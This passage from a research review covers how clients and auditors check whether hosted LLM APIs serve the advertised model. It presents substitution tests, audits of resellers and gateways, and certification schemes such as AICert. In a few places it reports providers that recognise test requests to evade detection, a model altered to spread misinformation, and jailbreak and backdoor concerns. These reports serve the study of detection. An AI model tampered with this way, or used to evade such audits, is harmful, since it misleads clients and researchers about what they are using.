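P(accusation) = P(every p_g ≤ α) ≤ P(p_g* ≤ α) ≤ α

The tester does not need to know which deployment the provider chose, and the guarantee holds however many queries the tester sends.

CertClaim, the resulting test, combines several kinds of evidence. The auditor gives the service coding tasks and records how the agent works through them, such as how often it runs tests and how it recovers from errors. The auditor also asks separate questions, including a version of RUT when the weights are available. CertClaim pools all the evidence for each deployment before comparing deployments. Otherwise, a substitute could pass by matching one listed deployment's working style and another's word choice,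 even if no single deployment matched both.

Lu and colleagues evaluated CertClaim in 18 settings, covering eight claimed models. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 7.1%, against a target of 5%. They considered the rates above 5% consistent with the target because the number of audits was small. CertClaim detected every complete substitution in 16 of the settings and 80% in the other two, which both involved the coding model Devstral. Most of the substitutions it missed used blends of Devstral's weights with a small proportion of its predecessor's.

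The version of Qwen3.5-27B with its refusals removed is relevant because the intruder at Prime Intellect made the same kind of change to a different model. Observing how the agent worked on one batch of tasks exposed the modified version only 22.5% of the time, and it took four batches to reach 100%. With the separate questions included, one batch was enough to reach 100%.

Adding deployments to the list can only reduce the power that such a test can achieve, because a substitute model might match any one of them. The guarantee depends on the list being complete and on the provider keeping to one deployment throughout the audit. Providers rarely publish such lists, so Lu and colleagues built theirs from model documentation, the options that services offer and common practice. An honest provider with an unusual setting missing from the list would have no protection.

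### API-TAIL and partial substitution

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) accept the same principle in *API-TAIL* but focus on providers that substitute only some of the answers. They reason that an honest change of settings shifts all the answers together, whereas partial substitution adds individual answers that stand out from the rest.

API-TAIL requires the claimed model's weights and measures how surprising each answer is to that model. The surprisal of a token is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. Their surprisals are 0.11 and 2.30, and the average weighted by probability, called the entropy, is 0.33. This is the average surprisal expected at that point if the model wrote the text. The excess over the entropy is −0.22 if the service returned the likelier token and 1.98 if it returned the other.

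API-TAIL adds up the excess over all the tokens of an answer and divides by the variation to be expected from chance:

z(T) = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token *t*, Hₜ is the entropy at that position and σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal. All three depend on the temperature T that the tester assumes the provider used. An answer by the claimed model at temperature T should have z close to zero, and an answer by another model is likely to contain tokens that raise z.

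The tester does not know the provider's temperature, so API-TAIL estimates it. It tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one for which the sum of the whole batch's z scores is closest to zero. This removes much of the shift in z scores caused by honest changes, including some unrelated to temperature. The test then counts the answers whose z scores are still above 3.

If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, a batch of 200 honest answers would contain about 0.3 such outliers on average. In practice, honest settings can produce several. Mei and colleagues therefore generated answers with the claimed model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they found the number of outliers that 95% of honest batches did not exceed, and they used the largest of these numbers as the threshold. The threshold was between 5 and 8 outliers per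 200 answers, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

They then tried the test on 26 real endpoints that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it through OpenRouter and appeared to be honest and conventionally configured. The highest false-alarm rate on any endpoint was 6.9%. They chose the endpoints largely from what providers disclosed, together with a short check that the endpoints applied the temperature setting. No one independently verified that all 26 were running the advertised weights.

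The results depended heavily on which configurations counted as legitimate. An earlier study by the same group had found that Qwen's developer applies a penalty on repeated words at its own endpoint. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties off the list of legitimate configurations, the test flagged that endpoint in 26.9% of short-answer audits, compared with 3.5% when they included them. They had also set aside ten endpoints with unusual settings. API-TAIL flagged one of these, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

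Mei and colleagues measured the test's power by replacing a share of the claimed model's answers with answers from six cheaper or older models. The test used 200 requests, and each combination of substitute, claimed model and answer length was a separate setting. With 10% of the answers replaced, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, with a median of 0.99. The chance that a sample of 200 contains no replaced answers is less than one in a billion (0.9²⁰⁰), so the remaining failures come from substitutes that write too much like the claimed model.

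All three weak results involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed Qwen model. On short answers, power was 0.33 when an outside provider served it and 0.42 when the developer did. On long answers, power was 0.69 for the outside provider's copy but never exceeded 0.07 for the developer's, even with 25% of the answers replaced and 400 requests. The two copies were nominally the same model, so how a substitute is run can matter as much as which model it is. Mei and colleagues do not explain the difference.

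They also gave Model Equality Testing and RUT the same list of legitimate configurations. With short answers and 10% substitution, both tests then had no power against the main substitutes. Lu and colleagues recalibrated older tests in a similar way and got better results, but they were looking for complete substitution. Even then, each test missed at least one substitute. For example, the recalibrated Model Equality Testing worked well on all five closed models but did worse than chance on the Qwen model with its refusals removed.

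Neither paper directly compares CertClaim and API-TAIL. CertClaim, too, loses power when a provider mixes models. Its average detection rate ranged from 71% to 100% across the open-weight models when about a quarter of the traffic was substituted. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 50% when 30% of calls went to a smaller model, and using four times as many tasks did not improve it.

### Providers that recognise a test

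All these results assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. Cai and colleagues warn that if a provider recognises a test, it can send the test to the genuine model. Tests with fixed or public questions, including standard benchmarks, are the most vulnerable to this evasion.

Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim against a simulated provider that recognised half of the separate questions and passed them to the genuine model. Detection of a 4-bit copy fell from 100% to 15%, because the copy's behaviour as an agent on coding tasks was almost indistinguishable from the genuine model's. CertClaim still always detected substitutes that behaved differently as agents.

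The best defence is to make the test look like normal work. A simple text classifier that had seen ten earlier audits detected at least 99.6% of audits based on artificial coding tasks, while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary requests. When the auditor used real bug reports from the same software projects as other users' requests, the classifier detected at most 1.1%, about the same as guessing. Fresh questions are also harder to recognise, and Fang and colleagues designed KBF so that an auditor can keep generating them. Cai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no software test available to clients holds up against a determined provider, and look to secure hardware instead.

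### What the tester must already have

Every one of these tests needs something trustworthy to compare the service with.

| Test | What the service has to answer | What the tester needs from the claimed model |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, about 10 times each | As many answers from a trusted copy, at the same settings |
| RUT | 100 prompts, once each | The weights, to generate and score 100 reference answers per prompt |
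| LLMmap | 8 fixed queries | Stored templates for the claimed model and its rivals |
| KBF | 105 to 681 factual questions, depending on the model | A trusted endpoint, to find the questions and measure its consistency |
| API-TAIL | 200 prompts, once each | The weights, run in 16 to 19 configurations |
| CertClaim | 6 coding sessions and a set of separate questions | The weights or a trusted endpoint, run in 6 to 9 authorised deployments |

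Testing an open-weight model can be quick and cheap. API-TAIL's scoring takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, and the requests cost less than $0.16 per audit. RUT and API-TAIL can't be used on closed models, and the other tests then need an endpoint that the tester already trusts, normally the developer's own. To check the developer itself, Gao and colleagues suggest using their test to compare its current answers with its earlier ones. This can show that something has changed, but not whether the earlier model was the right one.

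A provider's cooperation could make verification easier. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that a trusted auditor equip each model to leave a secret statistical mark in the summaries of its reasoning. The auditor can later check a summary for the mark without any reference answers. But this authenticates only the summary, so a provider could still have another model write the answer.

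Even researchers can have trouble finding a reference they can trust. Lu and colleagues reached the five closed models in their study through a commercial gateway, and they acknowledge that the gateway's labels do not establish exactly which model answered. Their results show that CertClaim can tell the endpoints apart, but do not confirm that each endpoint served the model named on its label.

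## Audits of services on the market

Researchers who test a commercial endpoint do not know which model is behind it, so they cannot check their conclusions as they could in a controlled experiment. They can only report that the endpoint's answers differ from a reference or resemble those of another model. The strength of this evidence depends on the reference they used, which endpoints they tested and when they tested them.

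### Hosts of open-weight models

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied Model Equality Testing to 31 endpoints at nine companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, that served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta released. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would flag only one or two endpoints, so most of the differences were probably real.

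A real difference can result from quantisation, a watermark or a wrongly implemented sampling setting, as well as from substitution. The size of the difference does not establish its cause. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different language model would have been, but a serious fault in the serving software could also cause this.

Lu and colleagues showed that a test against a single reference configuration can also flag honest hosts that use other settings. Mei and colleagues found unusual settings at ten of the 36 OpenRouter endpoints they classified for *API-TAIL*. Eight served the weights at about 4 bits, six ignored the client's requested temperature, and two added their own system prompt. Some did more than one of these.

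These settings matter more for some models than for others. API-TAIL flagged the three 4-bit Qwen endpoints in at most 0.3% of audits. With long answers, it flagged the five 4-bit Gemma endpoints in 2% to 53% of audits, although four of those five also ignored the temperature setting.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compared hosts with each other. In July 2026, Bruckner asked 165 models on OpenRouter, in four languages, for one-word answers such as a random number, a colour or the result of a coin flip. Models are bad at answering randomly, and their most common answers differ from model to model. For example, Qwen3-Max picked 42 every time it was asked in English for a number between 1 and 100. Bruckner measured how far apart two sets of answers were on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.227 between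 two hosts of the same model and 0.463 between different models.

Ten of the 34 pairs of hosts that offered the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The typical distance between different models is the median, not the 5th percentile, so Bruckner overstates the result by describing these ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do. The furthest-apart pair, Cloudflare and Parasail serving Llama-3.2-3B, did exceed the median, with a distance of 0.716. Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI were 0.392 apart when serving GPT-4. A gap between two hosts does not show which of them departs from the original model, and Bruckner notes that updated weights, permitted quantisation or caching could explain it.

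Bruckner's most striking match was between the open-weight Qwen3-235B and Palmyra X5, which its developer, Writer, markets as its own proprietary model. The distance between them was only 0.141, about the same as between two samples from a single model. This is evidence about Palmyra X5's origin rather than about substitution, because Writer's clients may still be getting exactly the model that Writer sells under that name. But the method is an unreliable guide to ancestry, because it placed an Nvidia model derived from Llama closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

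The developer of an open-weight model can also audit outside hosts, and it has the best reference to compare them with. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, publishes a "vendor verifier" that compares other hosts with Moonshot's own service, mainly on whether the model calls external tools correctly. This is useful to clients who build agents, but a host running the right weights could still fail because of faulty software around them. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so the hosts it tests are its competitors.

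### Unofficial resellers of frontier models

Zhang and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit of resellers. They studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to closed models in places the developer does not serve, use their own accounts with the developer, and do not document where they send requests. This definition excludes Azure, OpenRouter and software that forwards a client's own credentials.

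Zhang and colleagues began with papers accepted at the 2024 ICLR and ACL conferences. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 had code that called a hosted language model, and 21 of those 92 used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, looked for new shadow APIs in those projects, and repeated this until they found no more. They found 17 services in total, used in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their results.

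They audited three of the services in depth between September and December 2025, choosing them for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Each service offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. The developers' own endpoints served as the reference.

The fingerprinting tool LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a model other than the claimed one. Five of these mismatches were at one reseller, four at another and two at the third. LLMmap matched another three endpoints to the claimed model, but at an unusually large distance.

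The 11 mismatches are not equally strong evidence of cheating:

| Claimed model | Closest match | Resellers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason at length first | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek version | 1 |
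| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |

The first four mismatches are what one would expect from a reseller cutting costs. The fifth, an earlier DeepSeek version, could be an outdated copy or a misidentification of a close relative. In the last three, the closest match was a larger or newer relative of the claimed model, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. The tool may have misidentified related models. Zhang and colleagues measured a 3% false-alarm rate on endpoints they had set up themselves, but changes to an honest service's settings have produced far more false alarms in other experiments.

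Even in the GPT-5 case, LLMmap may well have named the wrong substitute. The two endpoints it matched to GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model with 9 billion weights should have done much worse. Model Equality Testing also flagged both endpoints, so their answers probably did differ from the official ones.

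The match between GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9% on the GPQA science questions, close to the official GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%. On AIME, however, it scored 3.3%, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4o-mini. A client who tested the endpoint only on GPQA could easily have missed such a swap.

### When the fingerprint matches but the accuracy falls

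The largest loss of accuracy occurred on three resellers' endpoints that LLMmap's fingerprint check identified as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam, while the resellers' endpoints each answered about 37% correctly. On a test of legal reasoning, they scored 40 to 43 points below Google's.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have been running the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced to save money, but they could not confirm this. The three resellers matched Google's answers on between 49.57% and 49.65% of MedQA questions. Such similar figures suggest a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or the same handling of one setting. A client who asked medical questions would have been badly served even if the model's name was correct.

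Some endpoints priced at or above the official rate resembled a different model from the one advertised. One reseller charged more than seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its endpoint resembled Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, but that endpoint resembled GLM-4-9B. Another charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but its endpoint resembled Qwen2.5-7B. Across the 24 endpoints, Zhang and colleagues found no significant relationship between price and loss of accuracy. They say this refutes the idea that more expensive resellers are more faithful, but 24 endpoints at three companies are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

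They are more cautious in their claims about identity. They do not infer a reseller's intent from a fingerprint match, and they cannot tell whether a substitute was quantised, fine-tuned or trained to imitate the claimed model. They do not extend their findings to the 14 services they did not test.

### Commercial gateways

Lu and colleagues cite *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that silent substitution already happens. Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways, which offer models from several developers through one interface. They do not name the gateways.

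Lin and colleagues first sent questions about mathematics, science, geography and recent events to the developers' own endpoints. They asked for each answer in a fixed format that listed the reasoning steps separately. They then trained a classifier for each of 24 models on features such as the number of steps, the length of the answer and whether it was correct. Finally, they sent questions to the gateways and counted how many answers the classifiers attributed to the claimed model.

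For GPT-5, the share was 97% on OpenAI's own service and ranged from 13% to 97% across the nine gateways that offered the model. The gateway with the 13% share may have used GPT-5 for more of its answers than that, because adding a system prompt or limiting reasoning could change the length and structure of answers enough to mislead the classifier. Lin and colleagues did not test the classifier on honest services with altered settings. When discussing this result, they write only of "possible model substitution", but they are less cautious in the abstract.

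One gateway scored between 82% and 91% on 16 models but between 41% and 71% on seven others, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A setting applied to all traffic would probably have affected all the models, so this gateway seems to have treated some of them differently. Another gateway scored at most 63% on every model it offered, which such a setting could explain as well as widespread substitution could.

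Lin and colleagues also tested whether models kept track of details over 25-turn conversations. They told the model its profession and favourite toy, changed the toy partway through and asked about both at the end. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed both final checks in all five conversations. The model at one gateway passed one check once and the other twice. The gateway may have used a weaker model or silently dropped the early part of the conversation. Two gateways also charged 7.6% and 62.8% more for GPT-4o than their published prices implied.

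### Changes under an unchanged name

Researchers have also looked for changes in services over time, including in an official service of the kind that audits of resellers and gateways use as a reference.

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tracked the system fingerprint, a code in OpenAI's responses that is meant to reveal such changes. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 11,600 responses for each of six model names, using the same prompt, settings and account. The responses for each name contained between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint appeared in more than 18.8% of a name's responses. Four of the six names were dated versions, which clients generally expect to stay fixed.

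The code does carry some information about the model. The undated name `gpt-4o` shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 version, which OpenAI says it pointed to, and none with the May or November versions. But OpenAI does not explain publicly what makes the code change, and a new value might reflect different hardware running identical weights. Ristea and Mavroudis did not measure whether the answers changed, so their data do not show that OpenAI altered the models. They do show that clients cannot use the code to confirm that a model is unchanged. The data also weaken one of the signals Lin and colleagues use to detect a possible model switch by the gateway, the appearance of several fingerprints within a conversation.

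*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes daily checks of the answers from 53 endpoints over 23 days in early 2026. The checks used prompts to which a model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another, and they found lasting changes at eight endpoints. One change matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which on 29 January had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. A client who missed the notice would have kept using the old name without knowing that it led to another model. The causes of the other seven changes are less certain.

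Hourly monitoring of this kind would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe another inexpensive method, which can detect a single step of extra training but needs an endpoint that returns log probabilities. They developed it because earlier tests cost too much to run regularly, so most model updates went unmonitored.

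### Why there is no rate for the whole market

The evidence of substitution is strongest for unofficial resellers and some gateways, where fingerprints that point to cheaper models sometimes coincide with large losses of accuracy. Among hosts of open-weight models, differences are common, but disclosed precision, added prompts and ignored settings can explain many of them. For official services, the evidence concerns changes over time. No study has run the same test on all three kinds of service, so how much they differ is unknown.

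The studies also chose their endpoints in very different ways:

| Study | Date | What it sampled | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Summer 2024 | 31 endpoints for Llama models | Meta's released weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | September to December 2025 | 24 endpoints at three resellers popular with researchers | Developers' own endpoints |
| *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* | Early 2026 | 53 of 93 candidate endpoints, those with a suitable test prompt | The same endpoint's earlier answers |
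| Ristea and Mavroudis | March to May 2026 | Six OpenAI model names | Other responses under the same name |
| Bruckner | July 2026 | 34 pairs of hosts on OpenRouter | The other host in the pair |
| Lin and colleagues | Published in 2026 | Ten unnamed gateways | Developers' own endpoints |

None of these audits used a random sample of the market. Zhang and colleagues found resellers through academic code, so they would have missed services that only businesses use. Bruckner left out models that cannot answer without reasoning first, which excludes many of the most capable ones. Hosts on OpenRouter may also be more reliable than others, because the marketplace can remove them.

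The figure of 45.83% is especially uncertain because the 24 endpoints belong to only three companies, whose failure rates ranged from 25% to 63%. Testing three other companies could have given a very different result. The figure also does not measure the share of requests that went to the wrong model, since some endpoints carry far more traffic than others.

The count of failing services could be too high, because honest services with unusual settings can fail, or too low, because providers that substitute models only occasionally, or that recognise test requests, can pass. Results also go out of date quickly. The endpoints Gao and colleagues tested served models that are now more than two years old, and a host that failed in 2024 may have fixed its software since.

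### Consequences for published research

Scientists who measure a model through a third party may unknowingly measure the wrong model or a badly configured copy. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals accepted 116 of the 187 papers that Zhang and colleagues found. The projects associated with the most widely used reseller had more than 5,900 citations.

This does not show that the papers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat any of the original experiments. They tested the resellers in late 2025, but many of the papers are from 2024 or earlier, when the resellers may have behaved better or worse. Zhang and colleagues also stress that using such a service is not misconduct in itself, since many of the researchers work in countries where the official services are unavailable.

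Resellers' versions of models can particularly distort safety research. Zhang and colleagues used several known techniques to get models to answer harmful requests, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. With one technique, Google's official version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, but the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who used a reseller would have concluded that the model was safer than it was. With another technique, one reseller's version of GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, twice the official version's score, though both scores are very low.

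A model can still change over time when clients use the official service instead of a reseller. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that if a second team cannot reproduce a result, the original finding may have been wrong, the methods may have differed, or the model may have changed under the same name. Without a fixed reference, the second team cannot tell which.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers report the endpoint's exact address, the model version and the date of access, and keep the raw responses with their metadata. They also advise testing an unofficial endpoint before the experiment and repeating a few test questions daily or every few thousand requests. Some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges, and independent websites offer to test endpoints automatically. A badge that the reseller awards itself is little evidence of which model answered. Saved responses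 are more useful because other researchers can re-examine them with better tests after the endpoint has changed or closed.

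## Certification services and what they must be given

A certificate is more credible if someone other than the seller issues it. But a certifier can examine only what it is given, and developers often want to keep their weights, data and training methods secret. Two services illustrate this trade-off. Hugging Face tested finished models and signed the scores, while AICert, a tool from the startup Mithril Security, records how a developer trained a model.

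### Hugging Face's automatic evaluator

Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website where developers share models and datasets. Developers usually report their own test scores. In *Announcing Evaluation on the Hub* (2022), the company warned that such scores can suffer from bugs, small differences in method, "or worse". It introduced an automatic evaluator that could test the Hub's models on its datasets.

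A user chose a dataset, a task, the metrics and the models to compare. Hugging Face's computers ran each model on the dataset and calculated the scores. A bot then proposed adding the scores to each model's card, the page that describes the model, and the model's owner could accept the edit. The user did not have to own the models, and Hugging Face itself tested hundreds of models for the launch.

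Anyone who can edit a model card could type in a better score. Hugging Face therefore began attaching a verification token to each result, in the form of a JSON Web Token, a short record with a digital signature. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Cards*, the token is used to check whether a score came from the company's evaluation service. Hugging Face determines whether to mark a result as verified and tells users not to set the mark themselves. When it introduced the tokens, its bot sent a message titled *Add verifyToken field to verify evaluation results*, asking owners to accept them so that their existing results would stay verified.

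The token shows who calculated the score, but a correctly calculated score can still mislead. The test datasets were on the Hub, so a developer could have trained a model on them, and a model that has memorised the answers will score well.

The evaluator could also run only the tests that Hugging Face had built into it. The tool's code lists 41 metrics and ten types of task, including classification, translation and summarisation. The tasks do not include open-ended conversation, the main use of today's hosted models.

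### What a test of the finished model cannot certify

In their *Laminator* paper, Duddu and colleagues name three things that this kind of service cannot certify.

A certifier cannot verify a property of training data if the developer is not allowed to disclose that data. Suppose a hospital wants to prove that half the patients in its training data were women. The certifier would have to count them in the patient records, which the hospital may not be allowed to share, because the finished model does not contain a reliable count.

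A certifier may also be asked to confirm that a developer used a particular training method. Duddu and colleagues' examples are differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training record, and training that aims for equal treatment of different groups. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, which adds random noise at each step. Two models could get the same test scores even if only one was trained this way, and a certifier who sees only the weights cannot confirm which one it was.

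The last is that a given answer came from the model. The certifier runs the model on test questions, but the provider may run something else on the client's questions.

A developer could overcome the first two limits by giving the certifier the dataset, so that it could count the women, and letting it run the training, so that it could confirm the method. To overcome the last limit, the certifier would also have to answer the clients' requests.

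A trusted organisation must vouch for some properties, because no calculation can establish, for example, that a dataset was lawfully collected or suits a medical purpose. The hardware-based remedy that Duddu and colleagues propose still relies on outside certifiers for this.

### The evaluator has closed

The evaluator no longer runs. Its code begins with a notice that Hugging Face has archived the project, and the form for ordering a test is disabled. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Evaluation on the Hub* page showed a "runtime error" for the evaluator, its leaderboards and a related tool for analysing errors. The company's current overview of testing methods, *Evaluate on the Hub*, does not include the evaluator.

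The same page dates the evaluator's last change to 27 November 2023, which suggests that Hugging Face had already retired the service when Duddu and colleagues described it in 2024 as a current offering. Their point about its limits does not depend on whether it was running, but developers could probably no longer get such a certificate.

Hugging Face launched a replacement, Community Evals, in February 2026. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), a benchmark's owner publishes a specification of the test, and the benchmark's leaderboard automatically shows the scores stored with each model. Any user can submit a score for any model, but the model's owner can reject the submission or hide the result. The system keeps a dated history of changes to the score files.

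Most of these scores need no certifier. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* lists only the benchmark, the task and the score as required in a record, and still describes the system as a work in progress. The "verified" badge also requires a valid token showing that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with the testing program Inspect.

The listed fields include the dataset version but not the version of the model's weights. The score is attached to whatever model is stored in the same place. Unless the token itself fixes the version, a developer could replace the weights and keep the old weights' verified score. Details of the test setup, such as whether the model could use tools, are optional.

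### AICert and the record of a training run

Mithril Security started from the problem that test scores may not show that a model has been tampered with. In 2023 it altered an open-weight model, GPT-J-6B, to spread misinformation and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change, as Millet recalls in *AICert v1.0*, so a certifier that ran them would have reported accurate scores without detecting the sabotage.

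AICert, which Mithril developed with the non-profit Future of Life Institute, instead certifies where the weights came from. Aguirre and Millet (2024) explain in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* why somebody has to record this during training. Running the same code on the same data twice can produce different weights, so an auditor cannot confirm a developer's account by repeating the run, even if the auditor can afford to.

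The record depends on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. A TPM has a set of numbered registers, each of which holds a hash. Software cannot simply write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only "extend" the register, which combines the old value with a new measurement:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. If a machine loads a tampered operating system, the TPM records the system's hash, and software that starts later cannot erase that record without restarting the machine. On request, the TPM uses a key that never leaves it to sign a "quote", a statement of the values in its registers.

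Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* sets out the steps for a developer who wants a certificate:

1. AICert starts a virtual machine at a cloud provider from a fixed system image that anyone can inspect. As the machine starts, the TPM records hashes of its firmware, operating system and other software in registers 0 to 13.
2. AICert hashes the certificate that identifies its server and adds the result to register 15.
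3. It hashes the inputs, including the base model and the training data, and adds the results to register 14.
4. It packages the inputs and runs the training with Axolotl, an open-source program for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).
5. It hashes the resulting weights and adds the result to register 8.
6. It requests a signed quote containing all the register values and returns this to the developer in a standard form, as the certificate.

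Anyone who later receives the weights can check the certificate with Mithril's software, which confirms that the signature comes from a genuine TPM and that the machine loaded the expected system. The software cannot check registers 8, 14 and 15, because their values differ for every run. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* tells users to compare these values with the hashes of the actual files by hand. A user who skips this step can confirm that AICert trained some model on some data, but not that it trained the model they received.

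The comparison is also vulnerable if it relies on SHA-1. Mithril names SHA-256 and SHA-1 as hash functions for the inputs, but researchers have been able to produce different files with the same SHA-1 hash since 2017. A dishonest developer could try to prepare a harmless file and a harmful one that share a hash, train on the harmful one, and show auditors the harmless one.

### Whom AICert's users have to trust

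With AICert, users don't have to take the developer's word for which files went into the training. Mithril Security states that they do have to trust the cloud provider and AICert's own software.

The cloud provider runs the machine and supplies a virtual TPM, a software version of the hardware component. A dishonest provider could falsify the record. Aguirre and Millet write that modern hardware makes certification possible "without relying on a trusted third party", but in Mithril's own account the cloud provider is a trusted third party.

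Users have to trust AICert's software because the TPM only records the hashes that AICert sends it and does not monitor the training itself. A faulty or malicious version of AICert could send the hash of one dataset and train on another. The TPM's record of the system software guards against a developer who secretly modifies AICert, but not against a flaw in the official version. The code is open for inspection, but when Aguirre and Millet wrote in July 2024, no third party had audited it, and its robustness was untested.

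A TPM also offers less protection than a trusted execution environment. It records which software a machine loaded but does not prevent the machine's owner from reading the data or weights in memory. Support for Azure's confidential-computing processors, which are meant to prevent this, was still only planned in July 2024.

### The limits of the certificate

Aguirre and Millet list several restrictions on using AICert. The developer needs an account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and must train on Azure's graphics processors. The training data must be publicly available online. AICert covers only fine-tuning, not training a model from scratch.

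The restriction to public data excludes the hospital in the earlier example and most other developers with data they cannot share. Even if AICert accepted private data, a hash would show an outsider only that the developer had used a particular dataset, not what was in it.

The restriction to fine-tuning matters more, because most of the information in a language model comes from its original training. AICert records a hash of the base model, as it does for other input files, but the hash does not show how the model was trained. Millet writes that AICert lets companies prove their models were not trained on copyrighted or biased data, but at best this applies to the data they added in fine-tuning.

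Aguirre and Millet also write that a verifier can confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a special input triggers. But they list detecting poisoned models and datasets among the problems they have not addressed. An AICert certificate would be valid for a model fine-tuned on poisoned data, as long as the hash matched. Mithril's technical overview makes a narrower claim. It states that AICert can certify only that a specific piece of code ran on some data, so somebody else has to examine the code and the data.

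### Does certification mean outsourcing training and inference?

The evaluator only ran finished models on test questions. AICert takes over the training but does not test the model or answer clients' questions. The complaint that certifiers take over both training and inference therefore fits neither service, and in their 2024 poster Duddu and colleagues name no service that does both.

"Outsourcing" is also a strong word for what AICert requires. Many developers already fine-tune on rented cloud machines, and using AICert would not require them to give the cloud provider anything more. They would, however, have to use AICert's software and settings.

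The complaint makes more sense as a claim about what full certification would take. A certifier that relies only on its own observations must run or supervise the training to vouch for the training method, and must produce the answers itself to vouch for where they came from. A certifier that did both would be the provider, and clients would have the same doubts about a different company. AICert partly avoids this problem because the TPM's record lets people check a training run they did not watch. Duddu and colleagues want to extend this approach to every answer.

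Handing a model over to a certifier is riskier when its weights are secret. The developer of an open-weight model loses nothing by letting Hugging Face run it, because anyone can already download it. A company with closed weights that gives a certifier a copy creates another place they could be stolen from. Certification by handover is therefore easiest for open-weight models, whose weights clients can already examine themselves.

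### "Verified" can mean only that the developer sent the score

Some marks require much less from the developer. The Evaluation Cards website collects test results for AI models, with information about how the testers obtained them. According to its accompanying paper, *Evaluation Cards*, the site covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

Developers can get a "verified" checkmark on the site by submitting results through their organisation's Hugging Face account. Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark* describes this as a signal that the numbers "come straight from the source". The mark prevents outsiders from inventing a score and presenting it as the developer's. It does not mean that anyone ran the test other than the developer, who has the strongest interest in a high score.

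A "verified" score on Hugging Face, by contrast, is one that Hugging Face's computers produced. A client who sees the word on both sites could easily assume it means the same thing.

### Signing the model's files

Model signing does not require the developer to give a certifier anything. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains the method. Its publisher, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft. A large model consists of many files, such as weights, settings and the vocabulary used to split text into tokens. The developer computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a "manifest" and signs the manifest. The recipient checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

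Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that a user can check a model by downloading it with its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then running an open-source program. The catalogue includes a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 of about 131 gigabytes. NVIDIA's signature on that copy proves that the user has the version NVIDIA published, which may differ from the one Meta released.

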